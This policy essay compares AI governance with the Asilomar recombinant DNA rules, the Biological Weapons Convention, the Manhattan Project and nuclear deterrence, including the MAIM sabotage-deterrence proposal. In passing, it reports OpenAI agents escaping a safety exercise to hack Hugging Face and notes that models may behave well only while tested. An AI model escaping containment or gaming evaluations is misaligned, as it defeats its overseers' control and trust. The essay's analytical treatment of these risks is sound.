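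Western governments learned how large the programme was from people inside it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in 1989, and a British and American team first visited the organization's sites in January 1991. Davis blames the sixteen years of ignorance partly on the ban. After 1969 governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and moved their specialists to other work. Even after Sverdlovsk, a senior British official called the threat "nebulous". Davis is not neutral, since he was one of the specialists who had struggled to be heard, but the dates support him. The Allies had made a similar mistake with the German bomb, when they hardly checked whether they were still in a race.

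### Why an early ban did not bring early control

The ban came very early for genetically engineered weapons. A working group at Asilomar warned of military uses in February 1975, and the convention took effect the next month. Soviet scientists had engineered strains by 1989 at the latest. The lag between the capability and the ban could therefore be as low as 1975 − 1989 = −14 years, but the ban controlled nothing in the Soviet Union. The control in general use was only a promise. If the control has to include a way to check compliance, nobody has built it yet, and the lag is still growing.

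(For older biological weapons the ban was late. Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese cities in 1940, which gives a lag of 35 years.)

Verification is hard because a hidden plant gives off no signal like the shock wave from a nuclear test. The plant can be small, and its owners can destroy a stockpile and regrow it from a few vials. From 1995 the parties to the convention negotiated a protocol on inspections, but the talks ended in the summer of 2001 after the United States rejected it (Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put defence and business secrets at risk (International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001)). Some other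 governments were also refusing to accept a text without concessions, so the talks might have failed anyway.

Iraq's secret programme gives some support to Mahley's first objection. Iraq started it in about 1974 and had filled missiles and bombs by the end of 1990. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors had far greater powers in Iraq than any protocol would have given them. They uncovered a great deal, but in 1999 Davis wrote that the scale of the programme was still unknown. Even so, weak inspection might have been better than none. Biopreparat had to maintain a civilian front at 52 sites, and regular visits would have made that more expensive and given more insiders a chance to talk.

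The convention still has no inspectors. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must also cover attacks on agriculture and risks that AI makes worse.

### The moratorium and Asilomar

In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours to DNA from a bacterium. The group planned to put the combined molecule into *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist who had heard of the plan from one of Berg's students, telephoned Berg to say how dangerous he thought it was. Berg was annoyed, but he talked to colleagues and dropped the experiment.

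At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier method. An enzyme cuts open a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and a gene from any other organism can join the loop. The loop goes back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene every time it divides. The audience was excited and worried, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy gave the job to a committee led by Berg, which published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria genes for toxins or for new kinds of antibiotic resistance.

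Nobody could enforce the moratorium, but Grace found that everyone observed it, including scientists who thought it unnecessary. Leo Szilard had sought similar restraint through a pact in 1939, but it failed when one laboratory refused.

About 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described what scientists and their universities might face if the research hurt someone. By several accounts, his talk frightened the audience into agreeing on rules the next day. The rules let most experiments resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*). Precautions would start strict and change as people learned more. A few experiments had to wait, including those with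 DNA from highly dangerous germs.

### Two barriers at once

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the four levels of physical containment, which roughly matched the four levels of risk from Asilomar.

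| Level | Risk | Main precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | Minimal | Good practice, as in a hospital laboratory |
| P2 | Low | Safety cabinets for work that throws up fine droplets |
| P3 | Moderate | Air flows into the laboratory, never out into the corridor |
| P4 | High | Scientists work through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets |

The second barrier was the bacterium itself. The ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, counted as level EK1. For EK2, scientists had to weaken it until no more than about one cell in 100 million could pass on the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required further tests to confirm this.

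The laboratory and the weakened strain together gave far more protection than either alone, as an example with an invented leak rate shows. Ten litres of culture might contain 10¹³ bacteria. If the laboratory lets out one in a million, 10⁷ escape. If one in 100 million of those survives, the expected number of survivors is 10⁷ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.1. The laboratory alone would leave ten million survivors, and the weakened strain alone would leave 100,000. As with the two strong links in a warhead, the multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. A leak that carried the nutrient broth out with the bacteria might defeat both. The guidelines allowed some trade-off between the barriers. For primate DNA, a scientist could use P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2.

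When the Asilomar conference opened, no EK2 strain existed. The geneticist Roy Curtiss volunteered there to make one (Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*). He called it χ1776, for the 1976 bicentennial of American independence. As *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* explains, it can grow only if someone supplies thymine for its DNA and diaminopimelic acid for its cell wall. The gut contains too little of the acid, so a cell growing there bursts. The strain is also sensitive to bile.

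Curtiss needed several defects because a bacterium can lose any one of them by mutation. Resistance to bile returns in roughly one cell in 10 million to one in a billion. If survival requires two independent mutations, each with a chance of one in 10 million, only one cell in 10¹⁴ will have both.

Asilomar and the guidelines restricted many of the riskier experiments to weakened strains, so researchers who wanted to do those experiments had a reason to help create or test the strains. Participants at Asilomar also agreed to share the strains freely. Making the experiments depend on the safeguard was probably the best idea in the whole episode. People who want a safeguard usually have to persuade others to fund it, but here the researchers most eager to proceed had the strongest motive to finish it.

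People foresaw the danger in the early 1970s. Boyer and his colleagues first put recombinant DNA into bacteria in 1973, and the guidelines were in general use three years later, in 1976. The moratorium and then the provisional rules from Asilomar covered about two of those years.

### How the rules were relaxed

Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, thought the recombinant DNA guidelines needed revision within six months. He admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they contained no procedure for changing them and gave nobody the power to make small exceptions. Environmental law required a long impact statement, and two groups of opponents sued, one of which tried to stop an experiment meant to measure the risk. The guidelines stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years.

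He also regretted that the molecular biologists had not brought in more experts on infection. Infection experts at a workshop in June 1977 agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it dangerous. From January 1979 NIH required less containment for most experiments, exempted the safest ones, and added a procedure for further changes. It then revised the guidelines about every three months. According to the National Library of Medicine, Curtiss came to regard work with K-12 as harmless and called for looser rules. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant strains, and Talbot knew of no actual harm.

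Congress considered 16 bills in 1977 to extend the guidelines to private companies and passed none of them. The companies followed the rules anyway. Grace thinks they were more careful than most universities, because they had more money for safety and more to lose from an accident.

### Grace's study and the critics

Because the hazard was close to non-existent, Grace found it difficult to say whether Asilomar succeeded. The scientists did what they set out to do, and laboratories generally became safer. But nobody learned whether the precautions would have been enough against a real danger, and χ1776 turned out to be less weakened than people had believed. Grace gives the example of an organism that escapes about once a month until better procedures halve the chance. The procedures remove half the problem if the organism causes a stomach ache, but they only delay the disaster by about a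 month if a single escape would destroy civilization.

David Baltimore, one of the organizers, opened the Asilomar conference by ruling out discussion of military uses and the genetic engineering of people. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the participants considered only the experiments they wanted to do, and neglected commercial use and misuse. Berg and Baltimore replied that sticking to scientific questions made agreement possible. They are probably right, and Berg recalled that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare. But Biopreparat was already about a year old, and few people understood better than the scientists at Asilomar what a hidden programme could do with the new methods. The organizers did not plan for them to consider how to detect one.

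The historian Susan Wright attacked self-regulation more generally. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, quotes her as calling it a "myth" that scientists under competitive pressure can judge their own work dispassionately. Grace's evidence supports this, since Berg and two other leading biologists all noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Wright also said that NIH dismantled the controls without adequate knowledge of the hazards, but this is less convincing given the 1977 workshop, the risk experiments and the decades of safe use since.

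### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

In 1984 American health agencies turned the four P levels into the biosafety levels that laboratories still use. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on them in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required the company to have stronger safeguards in place once a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

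The early versions of Anthropic's policy resembled the Asilomar rule that certain experiments must wait for a weakened strain. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That version also narrowed the security standard for the next level, which would no longer have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with special skills who tried to steal a model.

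Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite from February 2026, opens with recommendations for the whole industry, separate from what the company promises to do by itself. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models, and puts its commitments related to competitors in an appendix. In April the company said it remained free to pause development even where the policy did not require it (Anthropic, 2026), which is much weaker than a promise to stop. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

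GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. Some of the changes also add oversight. Since April, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. A policy that never changed would also have repeated NIH's mistake of 1976.

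But the biologists relaxed their rules after learning that the hazard was smaller than they had feared, whereas Anthropic dropped its firmer promise while evidence of danger was growing. Two weeks earlier, it had said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The difference is probably because Curtiss could build the missing safeguard within a year or two, so promising to wait for it meant only a short delay. Nobody knows how long it would take to make a very capable AI system safe, so a company that promises to wait might be committing itself to leaving the market.

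### Could AI developers hold their own Asilomar?

Asilomar worked partly because few laboratories could do the research, most of them depended on public money, and little was lost by delay. The first condition holds fairly well for AI, since only a handful of companies work at the frontier, fewer than the laboratories doing molecular biology in 1975. But the condition may not last. Berg recalled that his technique took rare skill at first, but that a year later a student in his laboratory discovered an enzyme that made it easy. Open AI models are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

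Frontier AI lacks the second condition. A scientist who ignored the 1976 guidelines risked losing an NIH grant, and most American biologists had no other funder to turn to. Private investors and customers pay for frontier AI, and they have no comparable reason to insist on safety rules. A California law supplies part of that pressure by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But each company decides what its framework says and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons. NIH, by contrast, wrote the rules itself after public hearings, and from 1978 at least six of the 25 voting members of its advisory committee had to be experts in fields such as law, public health and the environment.

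Delay would also set AI companies back much more than it did the scientists of 1974. There were no recombinant DNA products then, and the scientists who stopped lost about seven months on some of their experiments. An AI company with a lead of about four months would fall behind its competitors if it alone paused for seven. Anthropic and OpenAI recently put off training runs, which shows that companies will accept some delay, but each chose its own timing and neither agreed to a common rule.

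Berg wrote in 2001 that the approach would not work as well again, because newer disputes were "often entwined with economic self-interest". In the same journal, Alexander Capron and Renie Schapiro, who work on medical ethics and policy, added that people would suspect even scientists who urged restraint of protecting a competing technology. David Sacks made the same accusation against Amodei's plan in 2026. Berg and his colleagues largely avoided it because they asked for limits on their own experiments and had nothing to sell.

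## How far AI resembles a weapons programme

The biologists who met at Asilomar asked for a pause, which required little sacrifice from them. The best-known American proposals for AI are instead for fast, well-funded programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. Critics reply that AI is so unlike a weapon that the comparison does more harm than good.

### Calls for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first, MeriTalk reported, was for a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of thinking. The commission did not explain in detail how to spend the programme's money.

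The US Energy Department, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, adopted the comparison the next year. In February 2025, Gibbons notes, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post in which the department called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and promised that the United States would win. The White House has also compared its Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research, to the Manhattan Project, according to the historian Adam Tooze's Caixin column *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026).

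Some people want a project of the same size for safety. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, distinguishes a government Manhattan Project to advance AI from one to keep its development within safe limits. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, had already proposed the second kind in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). His proposal would require the leading companies to tell the government their plans in confidence and to work together on safety. The government would build secure data centres with no connection to outside networks, and companies could train the riskiest models only there. Outside scientists would get access to large models to study how the models work, and the government would train models for its own use.

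Hammond's project would also build models more powerful than companies could then afford, including some that might be dangerous. He thought this was the only way to find out what such models could do years before they became profitable. He chose the comparison because the Manhattan Project tried to master the bomb rather than delay it. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023), published the same week, called for a "San Francisco Project" to solve the technical problem of building safe AI, and admitted that nobody knew how.

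### What the original project cost

The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion up to the end of 1945, which Hammond puts at $24 billion in 2023 dollars. In its most expensive year it took about 0.4 per cent of the American economy. The same share of today's economy, roughly $30 trillion, would be $120 billion.

Nearly 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak in 1944, most of them building or running plants. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the town around them took about 63 per cent of the money, and the plutonium works at Hanford took 21 per cent. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, took about 4 per cent.

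General Leslie Groves and his scientific advisers did not know which methods would work, so they paid for several at once.

| Line of work | What happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| Separating uranium with magnets | Did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Separating uranium by pumping a gas through fine barriers | Supplied partly enriched uranium to the magnets |
| Separating uranium with heat | Started late and did the first small step |
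| Separating uranium in centrifuges | Groves's committee dropped it in 1942, though it later became the standard method |
| Making plutonium in reactors | Supplied the Trinity and Nagasaki bombs |
| Firing two pieces of plutonium together | Los Alamos gave up in July 1944 |
| Squeezing plutonium with explosives | Began as a small backup, and worked at Trinity |

The plutonium gun design failed because plutonium from a reactor contains an isotope that often splits on its own. The neutrons this releases would have started the chain reaction before the two pieces had come together, and the bomb would have fizzled. Los Alamos could change course within weeks because a small group had been working on the alternative for more than a year.

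### Would a crash programme work for safety?

Paying for parallel lines of work helps only if people can tell which line has succeeded. Groves could weigh the enriched uranium from each plant, and the explosion at Trinity showed that the bomb worked. Researchers have no comparable test for whether a very capable AI system pursues what its developers intend, and a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave well only until the test ends.

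Suppose each method of alignment has a 30 per cent chance of working. Funding five methods instead of one raises the chance that at least one works from 30 per cent to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. But suppose the available tests pass every method that works and half of those that don't. A method that passes then has a 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5) ≈ 46 per cent chance of working, however many methods the programme funds. The government could fund more methods with more money, but it would need a better test before it could rely on any of them.

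Hammond wants researchers to run into failures early, under controlled conditions, partly by training models to misbehave. He does not expect a laboratory to perfect a superintelligence. He argues that if alignment proves extremely hard, either the project will provide solid evidence for shutting AI development down or everyone was doomed anyway. The second possibility assumes that somebody would have built the same system without the project, which advocates of a ban hope to prevent.

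Companies have also already paid for some of the experiments he expected only a government to fund, since Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly hold models far more powerful than their public ones. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during a safety exercise, so a project that built dangerous models on purpose would first need much better containment.

Containment and verification suit a crash programme better than alignment as a whole does, because researchers can measure progress on them. They can count how often a test team breaks out of a confined system, or how often an inspector catches a hidden training run. Project Vela, which paid seismologists to tell nuclear explosions from earthquakes, is a closer precedent for this work than the Manhattan Project.

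### Racing in full view

Gibbons, who studies nuclear policy, argued in September 2026 that nuclear analogies are misdirecting American AI policy. She named the Manhattan Project framing as one of three parts of the comparison that need much closer study. She thinks the government needs "space and time" to deal with the many threats from advanced AI, and a programme dedicated to racing would leave it less of both.

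Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, raise a different objection to the commission's plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The original project was secret, but they point out that satellites would easily find a vast computing centre in the American desert. China would see it as an attempt to gain permanent dominance and would probably try to stop it. Many of the top researchers would also be Chinese citizens, which would make secrets hard to keep. Hammond's government data centres could cause the same alarm, since a rival could not easily tell whether a project was meant to study dangerous models or to use them.

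### Private companies and a state project

The US government ran the Manhattan Project, whereas companies build nearly all advanced AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two.

Companies did much of the work on the bomb too. DuPont built and ran Hanford, and a subsidiary of the photography company Eastman Kodak ran the magnets at Oak Ridge. But DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar, and the companies were contractors for a single customer, the government, which decided what to build and owned the result.

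Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, considers the amount of money invested in AI the main reason it is not another Manhattan Project. He cites a colleague's remark that ending the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Investors have put so much into AI that a government ordering a halt would have to consider their losses and the effect on the economy. The bomb project was also somewhat hard to stop, since officials worried about explaining two billion wasted dollars to Congress, but the sum was tiny compared with the war's other costs.

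AI developers and weapons scientists may be more alike than their employers are. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, uses Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to examine why scientists built something they knew could wipe out humanity. He found their reasons "eerily similar" to those AI developers give today, and expects people to build superintelligence if it is possible. His comparison helps predict how researchers will justify their work to themselves, but it is less useful for predicting who could make them stop, because a president could have ended the Manhattan Project with an order.

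### A general product and a single weapon

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) makes the fullest case against the nuclear comparison. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist who has worked at the Pentagon, and Lauren Kahn is an analyst at Georgetown University. They first argue that AI has a wider range of uses. Nuclear technology has one overwhelmingly important use in international politics and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI is spreading through the whole economy, and most of its military uses will be in areas like planning and logistics rather than weapons.

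Klyman and Piliero add that civil and military nuclear programmes are easy to separate, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or extracted plutonium. AI has no such dividing line, since a model that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make nerve agents.

They are right about AI, but they make the nuclear case look too easy. Röhrlich, drawing on her research into the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous use. Governments worked out that line over years of technical and political negotiation. The consultants who wrote the American plan of 1946 had started with the problem that bombs and power stations need mostly the same mines and plants. Governments could negotiate a line for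 AI as well, for example around systems that do AI research without people, but a badly drawn line would do more damage than in the nuclear case because many harmless businesses use the same models.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even one crude bomb changes how others treat it. AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. A rule against a country's first bomb is therefore easier to define than a rule against having AI. But the nuclear powers also thought improvements mattered, since they went on to build hydrogen bombs and missiles with ten warheads. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, though they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

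### Scarce uranium and copied software

Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium. Horowitz and Kahn see no equivalent in AI. The nearest candidate is advanced chips, which depend on one manufacturer in Taiwan and one supplier of chipmaking machines in the Netherlands. But smugglers have taken large numbers of restricted chips to China, Chinese companies may eventually make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

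Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat chips much as they treat uranium, by recording where the best ones are and keeping them from terrorists and small hostile states. Klyman and Piliero agree that chips are the one physical input both sides can use for control, and estimate that the United States and China hold more than two-thirds of the world's supply. They doubt that control can continue after a company releases a model, because anyone can copy it and removing its safeguards by further training is cheap.

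Controlling chips can therefore limit who builds the most powerful models, and how many copies anyone can run, more effectively than it can limit who uses an existing model. Chips also go out of date, so a country cut off from new ones falls behind within a few years, whereas almost all the uranium-235 in a bomb from 1960 is still there. This makes export controls somewhat effective even without a record of every old chip. How long they stay effective depends on how quickly algorithms improve, and recent progress has been fast enough to make any fixed limit on computation obsolete within months.

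### Agreement without a Hiroshima

Many writers think that the shock of seeing what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima made nuclear agreements possible. AI has caused no comparable disaster. In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) notes that planners could describe a nuclear war in detail, whereas descriptions of an AI catastrophe lacked the same rigour. He doubts that the public will ever fear AI the way it came to fear nuclear weapons after seeing pictures of Hiroshima and of hydrogen bomb tests.

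Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Governments took more than a decade after the war to create the first international nuclear agency, and several of the people involved thought it impossible to prevent the weapons from spreading. When President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, he also wanted to make nuclear technology look respectable and to secure American leadership. The Baruch Plan failed even though the United States presented it only ten months after Hiroshima. A disaster makes people willing to listen to proposals without making rivals trust each other.

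Nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, may be a better comparison for AI than nuclear explosions. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's centre for international security (CISAC), makes this comparison and warns that treating AI as a sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Scientists had to estimate the risk of nuclear winter from models because nobody could observe one, and they disagreed about how large the risk was. AI researchers are in a similar position, although incidents such as the Hugging Face attack now give them some direct evidence.

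### Systems that may act on their own

A warhead can't make decisions, and the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, finds no nuclear-age equivalent to the problem of making a very intelligent system pursue its owner's aims. Even the imagined doomsday machines of the Cold War, which would have fired automatically after an attack, were simple devices without aims of their own. Besides controlling people, as nuclear security does, AI safety has to control a system that might outwit them.

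This difference, more than any other, limits what the nuclear record can teach. The history of locks, inspections and treaties is still relevant because people would build, steal and deploy AI systems, but it offers no method for aligning them. Biology is a slightly closer comparison, although a microbe evolves blindly and does not plan. An escaped microbe can multiply and evolve resistance, so Roy Curtiss gave his weakened bacterium several defects instead of one.

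Hendrycks and colleagues think that controlling a population of AI systems that improve each other would resemble keeping a large organisation to its purpose, a task people never finish. If they are right, an alignment method that works on today's models would need continual checking and repair as the models changed.

### Seventeen years at ten times the pace

The nuclear powers had decades to correct their mistakes. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers who study the long-term future, expect AI to leave much less time for this. They note that worldwide research effort now grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast as the amount people can do. Once AI does as much research as people do, its growth would account for most of the growth in research, and a century of technical progress might take ten years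 or less.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) replays the century after 1925 at ten times its real speed to show what such rapid change would be like. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The 13-day Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the government had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

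Faster technological development is a problem when people and institutions can't speed up to match. People still need time to read, argue and sleep, and institutions have fixed schedules. The US medicines regulator, for example, must give at least 15 days' notice of an advisory meeting, even in a pandemic. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that technology developed at its usual rate while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

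Engineers had the first complete strong-link safety devices for nuclear weapons in about 1973, but 17 years later, in 1990, only about half of American warheads had the modern electrical design. The table gives a rough calculation of what the same delay would mean if technology advanced ten times as fast.

| How fast institutions fit the device | Length of the delay | Technical progress during the delay, in years at the old pace |
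| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times as fast as before | 1.7 years | 17 |
| Twice as fast | 8.5 years | 85 |
| No faster | 17 years | 170 |

If institutions moved at their old speed, half the systems would not have the device until seven years after the accelerated decade ended. Institutions would have to equip that half in about 20 months to allow no more technical change than occurred in the nuclear case.

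Some of the delay in weapons programmes would not recur with AI. Fitting a strong link meant taking a warhead apart or waiting for a new one, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers can add a safeguard for every user in an afternoon. It can't do that for copies people have already downloaded. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most in subjects that need few physical experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, and less in drug development. AI research is largely computer science, so AI could improve especially fast. AI would probably speed up inspections and treaties least, since people must negotiate them.

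The measured acceleration is still far below tenfold. But even at the twofold pace METR estimated for Anthropic's models, 34 years' worth of change would happen during the 17 years it took to set up an institution.

### Deterring a rival by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to borrow the main idea of Cold War strategy, mutual assured destruction, rather than wait for treaties. Under that doctrine, neither superpower dared to start a nuclear war because the other could destroy it in return. They call their version mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

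Suppose one country tries to build a superintelligence before anyone else. If it loses control of the system, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate the others. Rivals would suffer either way, so they have good reason to stop the project before it finishes. They could bribe employees to spoil the training data, hack the computers, or attack the power supply and cooling. As a last resort, they could fire missiles at the data centre. A government that expected this would not try to build a superintelligence first. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence already exists and that governments only need to recognise and maintain it.

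Maintaining deterrence requires each side to remain vulnerable to attack. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences so that neither would feel safe enough to attack first. Burying a large data centre to protect it would also undermine deterrence, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone will do so, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They want countries to put data centres far from cities, make them more open to inspection, and explain in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project.

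The proposal has the advantage of working without trust, and it recognises that a rival would not stand by. But a nuclear power threatened to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss, whereas under MAIM a country must act before anything has happened, on its own judgement of how close a rival is. That is closer to bombing a suspected weapons plant than to retaliating for a nuclear strike.

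A government would find it hard to judge whether a rival's AI project was dangerous. The Modern War Institute notes that American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet bomb, yet some senior officials still refused to believe the Soviets had tested one. A superintelligence would leave no similar evidence for a rival to collect, and even its makers might take a while to agree on what they had built. A government might therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one, and such an attack could start a war between nuclear powers.

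Sabotage also works best against a few large targets. If better algorithms let a developer train a dangerous model on a few hundred chips, spies will struggle to find the project. MAIM might slow an open race between governments, but it would do little about a company that loses control of a model during ordinary work.

### Matching the rules to the kind of AI

Horowitz and Kahn would rather improve the bodies that already regulate medicines, aviation and telecommunications than create an AI agency like the one for atomic energy. Those bodies manage technologies that, like AI, are widely available. This approach would suit most AI products. But a regulator that examines products may never see a model that a company keeps for its own research, and some of the most serious risks now seem to come from such models.

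Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering instead of choosing one model for everything. He asked how dangerous each was, what it cost to develop, and whether it depended on physical things that governments could control.

| Kind of AI | Closest precedent | How people governed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very dangerous, expensive, and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track | Nuclear technology | Governments agreed to control materials and inspect plants |
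| Low risk | The internet | Developers agreed on open technical standards |
| Potentially very dangerous but widely accessible | Genetic engineering | Researchers agreed on norms, and public bodies turned them into rules |

Vermeer treats encryption mainly as a warning. The American government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption software, but could not stop people from publishing and copying it. Genetic engineering is both a model and a warning. After scientists had called for a pause on editing human embryos, a Chinese researcher announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. Other researchers had known about the work and did not stop it. Vermeer thinks scientists could agree on genetic engineering more easily in 1975 because the group was small and the questions were mostly technical.

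His approach is more useful than arguing over whether AI is "like" nuclear weapons, because it identifies the features that matter for each rule. But a single AI capability can move from one row to another. Training the first model with a capability may require a data centre that inspectors could find. A few months later, an open model may do the same things on much cheaper equipment, before governments have agreed on how to inspect the first one.

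Vermeer also describes genetic engineering as having no military use. He explains that this reflects policy at the time of Asilomar, but the Soviet Union had already begun to plan weapons using the new methods. Someone who sorted technologies by what was publicly known in 1975 would have wrongly classed genetic engineering as non-military.

### A review of 43 studies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language studies that explicitly draw on nuclear history to learn about governing AI. Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, found the studies by searching academic databases and the web, and sorted them by the problem they addressed.

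| Problem | What the studies draw on | An example of what they conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early development | The years from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control | Safety research should not wait until the end |
| International security | Arms races and deterrence | Rivals might deter each other with threats of sabotage |
| International agreements | The atomic agency, arms treaties and inspections | Controlling chips may be easier than monitoring software |
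| Safety rules within a country | The regulation of nuclear power | Developers should have to prove that risks are below a set limit |

The last group has little to do with weapons, and Hatz found it the most optimistic. Nuclear power companies have to show a regulator that a plant is safe before they run it, and they report accidents and near misses. Special laws make the operator liable for an accident, often up to a fixed limit, and require insurance. Governments could adapt all of this to private AI companies without a treaty.

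Hatz mainly concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be valuable even where the two are very different. She argues that nuclear strategy supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, that failed policies show what to avoid, and that old proposals such as the Baruch Plan make ambitious ideas respectable. She also thinks researchers can learn from a successful nuclear policy that would not work for AI, because they have to explain why it would not.

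Her method makes this conclusion somewhat more likely, because she left out work that made no recommendations for AI. That would exclude a study that examined a nuclear case and concluded only that nothing in it applied. The 43 studies therefore show how researchers who found the comparison useful have used it, but not how often it is useful.

The case for learning from weapons programmes is strongest when they are used as a source of ideas. A reader can take the idea of an international monopoly on computing from the Baruch Plan of 1946, even if chips are nothing like uranium. But if the technologies don't have to be alike, people can also use a nuclear precedent to make a bad idea respectable. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission invoked the Manhattan Project when it called for a race to artificial general intelligence.

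A past failure is a warning for AI only if its cause is also present in AI, though the two technologies can differ in other ways. The Baruch Plan failed partly because inspections would have shown American generals where to bomb. This is a warning about AI inspections only if they too would expose something a rival could attack, as they might by revealing the location of every large data centre. Concepts borrowed from weapons programmes need the same kind of similarity. MAIM takes its name and logic from nuclear deterrence, but the Cold War version depended on each side being able to recognise an attack, and the AI version lacks that.

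### Few cases and many lessons

Hatz acknowledges that historians can't rerun events with one thing changed, and that there was only one Manhattan Project. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever had them, including South Africa, which gave them up, and credits the treaties. That may be right, or Kennedy may have overestimated how many governments wanted a bomb, in which case the treaties deserve less credit. People who know the outcome tend to judge the forecast foolish or the treaties brilliant, and they can't tell from a single history which judgment is right.

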